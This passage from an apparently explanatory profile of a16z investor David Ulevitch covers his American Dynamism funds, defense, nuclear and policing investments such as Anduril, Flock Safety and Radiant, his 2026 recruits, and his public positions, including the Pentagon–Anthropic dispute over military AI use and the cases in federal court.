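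In practice he concentrates on defense, energy, public safety and space, and on the factories and suppliers they need. He looks for suppliers by following a product back toward its raw materials, which he calls "shifting left". Anduril, for instance, needs motors, the motors need magnets, and the magnets need mined minerals. Many of these parts come from China. By the time of the 2025 conversation, China had put three of the firm's companies on its "unreliable entities list", which stopped them from buying Chinese batteries.

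The size of Ulevitch's fund rules out many suppliers. He told The Full Ratchet that a start-up making one small optical laser would probably be too narrow for it. A motor maker could be different if it supplied many of the companies he already backs. He has also invested in the Advanced Manufacturing Corporation of America (AMCA), which buys small component makers whose owners are retiring and uses new software to run them more efficiently.

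He prefers founders to start by selling to either the government or commercial customers, not both, because he thinks a new company has enough trouble learning to sell to one. Many founders pitch him products for both because they expect him to worry that the government is too small or slow a customer. He avoids what he calls science projects, so the practice has not invested in nuclear fusion.

These companies also earn money more slowly than software companies. A software company can sell any number of copies once it has finished the code, but a missile maker that wins a contract still has to build a factory and make the missiles before it can count the revenue. One of its products may be ready to ship while another needs 18 months of preparation, so its signed contracts can total much more than its income. Ulevitch therefore checks how long each contract takes to turn into revenue.

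Venture funds don't have to pay for all of this. Ulevitch gave the example of a company that might borrow $200 million against a $400 million government order to build its factory. Lenders will also finance machines that cost $3 million to $5 million each, because they can resell the machines. In the early stages, though, his fund has to cover the costs itself.

### From $500 million to $1.176 billion

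Boyle and Ulevitch announced in May 2023 that a16z would dedicate $500 million to early-stage American Dynamism companies. As those companies grew, they could also receive money from the firm's separate $5 billion growth fund.

The American Dynamism practice got its own fund in April 2024. *New Funds, New Era* (Horowitz, 2024) lists $600 million for it out of $7.2 billion raised across the firm. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) calls the next fund "American Dynamism Fund 2", so the 2024 fund was evidently the first. The money promised in 2023 therefore presumably came from the firm's general funds.

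a16z announced the second fund on 9 January 2026. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, gives its size as $1.176 billion, which Axios rounds to $1.18 billion. Some reports give $1.776 billion, which is probably the two funds added together, since $600 million and $1.176 billion make exactly that amount. The Full Ratchet's host introduced Ulevitch with a total of nearly $1.8 billion, which Ulevitch later broke down into almost $1.2 billion for the latest fund and about $600 million for the one before. The wrong figure may have spread partly because 1776 is the year of the Declaration of Independence.

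The second American Dynamism fund is almost twice the size of the first, but a16z's total raise also almost doubled, to more than $15 billion. American Dynamism received about 8% both times, so its share of the firm's money has not grown, at least in the funds that carry its name. The $6.75 billion growth fund that a16z raised in January 2026 can also invest in the practice's companies.

### Anduril, Flock Safety and Radiant

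Anduril, co-founded by Palmer Luckey, makes drones, missiles and Eagle Eye, a headset for soldiers. Ulevitch led a16z's investment, and Anduril has shaped how he judges later companies. The company buys its own machine tools and makes its own components where it can, to depend less on suppliers. It also designs weapons before the Pentagon has settled its requirements, which gives it a chance to influence them. Ulevitch expects energy and manufacturing to each produce more than one similar company.

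Ulevitch also led the investment in Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that makes cameras that read license plates and sells them to police departments and neighborhoods. Its business has led to a public dispute over surveillance. Ulevitch's biography doesn't date the investment, but he cannot have led it before October 2018. Sourcery counts it among the practice's early investments, along with Anduril and the manufacturer Hadrian.

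Ulevitch sits on the board of Radiant Nuclear, which is developing small fission reactors. He told The Full Ratchet that when a16z first invested, it thought of the reactor as a replacement for commercial diesel generators and considered what would happen if diesel reached $8 a gallon. Regulation makes that market hard to enter, but the US military can pay as much as $200 a gallon to get fuel to a remote base, and almost any other source of power looks attractive at that price. Ulevitch now expects the government to be Radiant's main customer for the foreseeable future.

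Ulevitch told Arena Magazine that Radiant was building a factory and had enough orders to plan a second. As a director of the company, he has good reason to promote its orders. Radiant was still a long way from turning them into working reactors, and would need a supply of fuel, clear rules and multiyear commitments from federal agencies.

### Which deals were his

Ulevitch's biography names nine companies in which he led investments. Four of them, Anduril, CX2, Flock Safety and Skydio, belong to American Dynamism. The other five, AnyRoad, Superhuman, Supermove, Vitally and Wingspan, are software companies of the kind a16z hired him to find, so he clearly did much of his original job. Because the list is alphabetical and incomplete, it doesn't show when he moved from one field to the other. The biography still says that he invests in enterprise software.

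Ulevitch led an investment in Skydio, which makes drones that fly themselves, but it must have come after the Series A that Andreessen Horowitz led in 2016, when he was still at Cisco. The 2016 Shield AI round was not his either. The firm also mentions SpaceX and Waymo, the self-driving car company, in accounts of its hardware investments, but Ulevitch does not list them as his. Arena Magazine includes Radiant and Erebor, a new bank for start-ups in fields such as defense and manufacturing, among his notable investments.

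### A hardware fund and new recruits in 2026

On 28 August 2026, Deutscher reported in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* that the firm had raised the Machine Age Fund. The fund is nearly as big as the second American Dynamism fund. It will invest in the equipment AI runs on, including chips, memory, networking and storage, and in complete systems such as data centers and robots.

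The firm justifies the fund by arguing that demand for AI has outgrown the supply of hardware. A rack of servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts. It now draws 100 to 250, and a16z expects 1,000 within three years. But hardware suppliers are used to growing by at most 20% to 30% a year. More founders are trying to fill the gap, and hardware companies now make up over a fifth of the start-ups a16z considers.

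Ulevitch signed the announcement with Horowitz, Casado, Raghu Raghuram and David George, according to the bylines on a16z's website. The announcement does not name any of them as head of the fund. The other hardware investor it names from American Dynamism is Erin Price-Wright. Ulevitch and Boyle had welcomed her in *Erin Price-Wright* (2024), where they argued that AI would transform factories, robotics and supply chains. A robot maker could now suit either fund.

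He was also hiring people with government experience. Boyle said in the 2025 conversation that the American Dynamism practice tests how well founders understand their customers, and that understanding those customers is very hard for anyone who has never served in the military or worked in government. Investors without that experience could have the same difficulty.

Ulevitch announced the first of the year's recruits in *Welcome General (R) Bryan P. Fenton* (2026) on 19 May. Fenton, a retired general who spent 38 years in the army, had led US Special Operations Command, which oversees special forces from all the services. Before that he commanded Joint Special Operations Command and was senior military assistant to two secretaries of defense. As a special advisor to the practice, he helps the founders it backs understand what the military needs and how it adopts new technology.

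Connor Love followed in July as a general partner, a more powerful position that lets him choose investments. Ulevitch wrote in *Connor Love* (2026) that founders in defense, space and manufacturing kept mentioning Love. Love graduated from West Point and was an army captain. In 2019 he gave up a place at business school to deploy to northern Iraq, and he had since spent six years in venture capital.

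Ulevitch and George then welcomed Colonel Jeffrey Glover and Greg Barbaccia, who both advise the American Dynamism and Growth practices, according to a16z. Barbaccia had been the federal government's chief information officer and chief AI officer. DiMolfetta reported in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (2026) that he would step down that summer. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (2026) that he would also return to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government. If he took up both roles as planned, he went from overseeing federal technology to working for one of its suppliers and advising an investor in others.

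## What he argues in public about AI, defense and policing

Ulevitch posts on X as @davidu and had about 91,000 followers there in June 2026, but he explains his views at greater length in essays for a16z's website, on podcasts and in press interviews. CSIS's *Investing in American Dynamism featuring David Ulevitch, General Partner at Andreessen Horowitz* (2025) lists the subjects he discussed with the Washington think tank that December, including competition with China and whether the United States could run a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests public money. Mostly, though, he talks about who should pay for national security, who should decide how the military uses AI, and what equipment the police should have, and his funds stand to gain if his view prevails on any of these questions.

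### Private money for national security

In *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation* (2025), Ulevitch argues that defending America depends on investors rather than the government. The country relies on China and other risky places for essential materials and technologies. Investors can normally guard against trouble in one industry by spreading their money across many, but Ulevitch thinks this can't protect them from a rival cutting off supplies that the whole economy needs. He concludes that pension funds, insurers and endowments should help rebuild American industry as part of their duty to the people whose money they manage. He says these institutions can wait years for a return, unlike corporate boards, which worry about the next quarter.

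He wants these institutions to replace ESG, the practice of choosing investments partly on environmental, social and governance grounds, with "Global Competition and Innovation". His proposal covers eight sectors, including semiconductors, energy, AI, biotech and space. He also wrote "Venture Capitalists Should Bet on America" for The Wall Street Journal. Ulevitch summarizes the article on his website as a case for rebuilding the country's industrial base and keeping its lead in critical technologies.

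His most striking evidence is that the United States led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in the early 2000s and now leads in only seven, while China leads in 57. The figures come from a report by the Council on Global Competition and Innovation. His website lists him as a member, without a joining date, and he doesn't mention the connection in the essay.

The figures match those that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published in August 2024 in its Critical Technology Tracker. For each technology, the institute took the most-cited 10% of papers from 2019 to 2023 and ranked countries by their share of them. China's lead in 57 fields therefore means that its researchers wrote more of the influential papers in those fields than any other country's. Ulevitch says that China has also pulled ahead in commercializing technology and controlling supply chains. He may be right about rare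 earths, but a count of papers isn't evidence for this broader claim, because a country can publish the best research on jet engines and still buy its engines abroad.

The argument about duty has a bigger problem. If a pension fund moves $1 billion into American factories and they fail, its pensioners bear the whole loss. But if the factories make an embargo slightly less damaging, everyone benefits, including the members of funds that invested nothing. A trustee who thinks only of the fund's own pensioners would prefer to let others pay. Ulevitch seems partly aware of this, because he calls for "massive, coordinated reinvestment", but getting reluctant people to pay for a shared benefit is usually a job for governments. Supporters of ESG make much the same argument as his about climate change, which no portfolio can escape either. His answer is that environmental goals are worth little to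 a country that can't hold its own against China.

He also says these sectors could earn unusually high returns. If they do, investors would have enough reason to back them without an appeal to duty. He calls his own practice's results "early, yet compelling" but gives no figures. The institutions he addresses are potential limited partners for a16z, which announced its second American Dynamism fund five months later.

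Elsewhere he gives the government a much larger role. He told Arena Magazine that a company might win a ten-year contract to make missiles while Congress approves the money one year at a time. The company then has no reason to buy more than a year's worth of parts, so production stays slow. He wants Congress to commit money for several years and the Pentagon to specify what a missile must do, such as its range and payload, without dictating the propellant. In the 2025 conversation that a16z published, he praised the US Covid vaccine program, in which the government agreed to distribute any vaccine that worked and left companies to invent it. He also objected to officials judging bidders by what they had delivered before, which shuts out start-ups.

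This is a better argument than the one in the essay. Private companies compete and take the technical risks, and the government is a dependable customer. But this arrangement also means investors can't do the job without Congress, which the essay plays down.

Private capital doesn't reliably serve the national interest either, and a16z's own portfolio is an example. Johnston surveyed 18 of the firm's most notorious investments, including Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts to make AI-generated advertising look like the work of real people. The firm invested $1 million in it in October 2025 through a program called Speedrun. Johnston criticizes the firm, which did not respond to a request for comment, and Ulevitch shouldn't be blamed for other people's deals. But these investments weaken his claim that capital markets are the best judge of what the country needs.

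### Who decides how the military uses AI

In March 2026, Semafor's Hoffman reported Ulevitch's view of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Ulevitch said he couldn't imagine putting himself in the position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and didn't want to be the person the military calls to ask whether it may "hit the enter button". He added, "But I also don't have a God complex." In his view, Americans elect leaders, the leaders make laws, and there is plenty of oversight. He trusts that system, so he wants the people who serve the country to have the best tools. He expected the dispute to sort employees between Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, which had been more accommodating.

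Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered the department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept.

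Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Claude was already helping the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic objected to only two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He said the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

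Hegseth answered in a statement that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose (Nguyen, *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). No American company had received that label before, according to Quartz (2026).

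The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so contractors could still use Claude for other work. He also apologized for the tone of an internal post about the dispute that had been leaked to the press.

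Amodei has a good reply to Ulevitch's remark about the enter button. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and that such decisions belong to the military. Anthropic ruled out two broad kinds of use in advance, so nobody would need to call Amodei before a strike.

He replies to the point about elected leaders that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would therefore allow a kind of surveillance that Congress never considered. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defense, but says today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving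 those systems.

Ulevitch's position still has some merit. If the law has a gap, Congress can close it. Voters can punish Congress if it doesn't, but they can't vote out a company's chief executive, and the next company might insist on worse conditions. Somebody also has to decide whether a new use counts as mass surveillance, and if the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed, the phone call he dreads might still happen.

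But this only shows that the Pentagon should be free to buy from someone else. Amodei agreed that it could, and offered to help it switch. In the remarks Hoffman quoted, Ulevitch did not address whether the government may also punish a company for refusing its terms. The courts have given two different answers to that question, because the Pentagon had acted under two laws and Anthropic had to challenge them separately.

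Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The judge called the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

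The Pentagon won the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. His reasoning is close to Ulevitch's view that such choices belong to the government, but the judges were interpreting a 2018 law on federal purchasing, not deciding who should make such choices in general.

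On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had still not decided on the request in early December.

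Ulevitch also seems more comfortable than Amodei with autonomous weapons. He told Arena Magazine that small, cheap systems can now find and attack a target without human intervention, even when the enemy is jamming their radio link. Such systems fit Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. But the two men may have different technology in mind, since Amodei was writing about the most advanced general-purpose models and Ulevitch was describing computer vision in drones and missiles, which has a narrower job.

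Ulevitch also does not expect machines to take over completely. In February 2025 he told Axios that regulation and policy would stand in the way of "a fully autonomous robot warrior". When he welcomed General Fenton to the firm in May 2026, he wrote that the point of better technology is not to replace the human mission. In the same post he praised software that can shorten critical decisions from hours to seconds. A commander with only seconds to decide may have to trust the software.

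### Police cameras and local votes

Ulevitch applies the same reasoning to the police. In the conversation a16z published, he said that government customers deserve the best technology and that holding it back from them seems wrong. He argued that even people who don't support the police should want them to have tools that make them more objective and effective.

In *We Can (and Do) Solve Crime* (2026), an essay about the license-plate camera company Flock Safety, Ulevitch and his colleague Alex Immerman argue that police fail to solve crimes mainly because they lack information. They say cars are a good source of it because criminals steal them and use them to get away. Older plate readers were expensive because each needed special hardware, trenches for power and cables, and permits. Flock's founders built their first camera in a weekend for under $1,000, using an Android phone, a solar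 panel and a battery.

The camera also records a car's make, model and color, so if a thief removes the plates, an officer can still search for a white Ford pickup with a roof rack and a damaged front end.

Ulevitch and Immerman cite Flock's claims that it helps solve 700,000 crimes a year and has helped in more than 1,000 missing-person cases, but they don't say how much a camera has to contribute to count as helping. They also report that Tulsa's police solved every homicide in 2024, for the first time in almost 50 years, and that Lakewood, Washington, had no homicides in 2025. These cities are hand-picked successes. Measuring the cameras' effect would require comparing many cities that installed them with similar cities that did not.

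Ulevitch led a16z's investment in Flock and sits on its board, so he is not a neutral judge. The essay mentions neither fact, and at one point it calls Flock's products "our cameras".

The main privacy objection is that the cameras record every car that passes, though nearly all of the drivers are innocent. One photograph of a car on a public road reveals very little, but enough of them can show where someone worships, sees a doctor or spends the night. Amodei described the same problem with purchased data. Flock faced this objection in early 2026, when a Super Bowl advertisement provoked a backlash over surveillance and the company's partnership with Amazon's Ring doorbells was scrapped, as Hoffman reported.

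Ulevitch and Immerman reply that critics overlook "vigilant protections" which ensure that nobody can use Flock for surveillance or to violate privacy. They don't describe any of these protections. To be convincing, they would need to say how long the company keeps its records, who can search them, and who checks the searches. They argue more convincingly that police without good evidence fall back on personal judgment, which can mean profiling, and that a clear record of a car can exonerate an innocent driver as well as identify a guilty one. But an officer still chooses which cars to search for and what to do with the results.

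Three weeks before the essay appeared, Ulevitch was more candid with Hoffman, saying that some places would decide they don't want crime and would "trade off having license-plate readers". A trade-off implies that the cameras have a downside, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's assurance that they can't violate privacy. What he told Hoffman is also easier to defend, because a town can reasonably accept some loss of privacy in return for safer streets.

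A local vote doesn't fully settle the matter. A town's cameras also record people who commute through it and can't vote there. When a neighborhood buys the cameras, a residents' association may make the decision without a public vote. Voters can judge the tradeoff only if they know how the police use the data.

Ulevitch's interest in police technology extends beyond cameras. In *The Plan to Make American Crime Obsolete* (2026), a discussion from May 2026, he, Glover and Sidhu talked about how police could use AI and sensor networks, and how drones could reach an emergency before officers do. Glover spoke about his work at Arizona's Department of Public Safety, and later became an adviser to a16z. TBPN Digest's *David Ulevitch on American Dynamism* (2025), a summary of a May 2025 interview, reports that Ulevitch considers public safety the most underrated field for venture capital and sees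 opportunities in automating 911 dispatch.

### Regulation and the risks of AI

When Ulevitch complains about regulation, he usually means the rules for factories, reactors and weapons. He told Arena Magazine that American regulators had become "no" people who care too much about paperwork and protecting themselves, when they should be helping companies comply with the law. According to the TBPN summary, he thinks a language model trained on nuclear regulations could speed up compliance by checking a change in a reactor's design against hundreds of thousands of pages in minutes instead of months. That would save a lot of clerical work, but judging whether the reactor is safe is harder than finding the rules that apply. As a director of Radiant Nuclear, Ulevitch also has a stake in faster approvals.

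Hacking is the AI danger Ulevitch knows best. He told Arena Magazine that attackers can try as often as they like and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect every way in. Most organizations can't afford the experts or tools to do that. AI agents could constantly monitor a network and test it for weaknesses at a price more organizations could afford. He acknowledged that AI also makes attackers more capable, but did not explain why defenders would gain more. His best reason for expecting AI to help defenders is that skilled ones are scarce, so cheap expertise should help organizations that have none.

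He has said much less about whether governments should regulate AI models themselves, or whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He addresses neither question in the August 2025 essay, the policing essay or the interviews with Axios and Arena Magazine. The closest he comes is in answering Axios about when robots would fight wars on their own, where he says the robot war of the film "Terminator" is still some way off.

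Ulevitch signed a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*, the August 2026 announcement that called for the firm to "accelerate the physical buildout of AI" and described this as a social and national imperative. It is fair to conclude that he wants more chips and data centers soon. But the announcement is a joint statement, and it does not cover safety rules for the models that will run on them. The firm has been much more active on that subject. Johnston writes that it successfully pushed for an executive order intended to undermine state AI laws, and that Marc Andreessen wants to shape national AI policy. Ulevitch may well agree with them, but he has not made that case in these essays and interviews.
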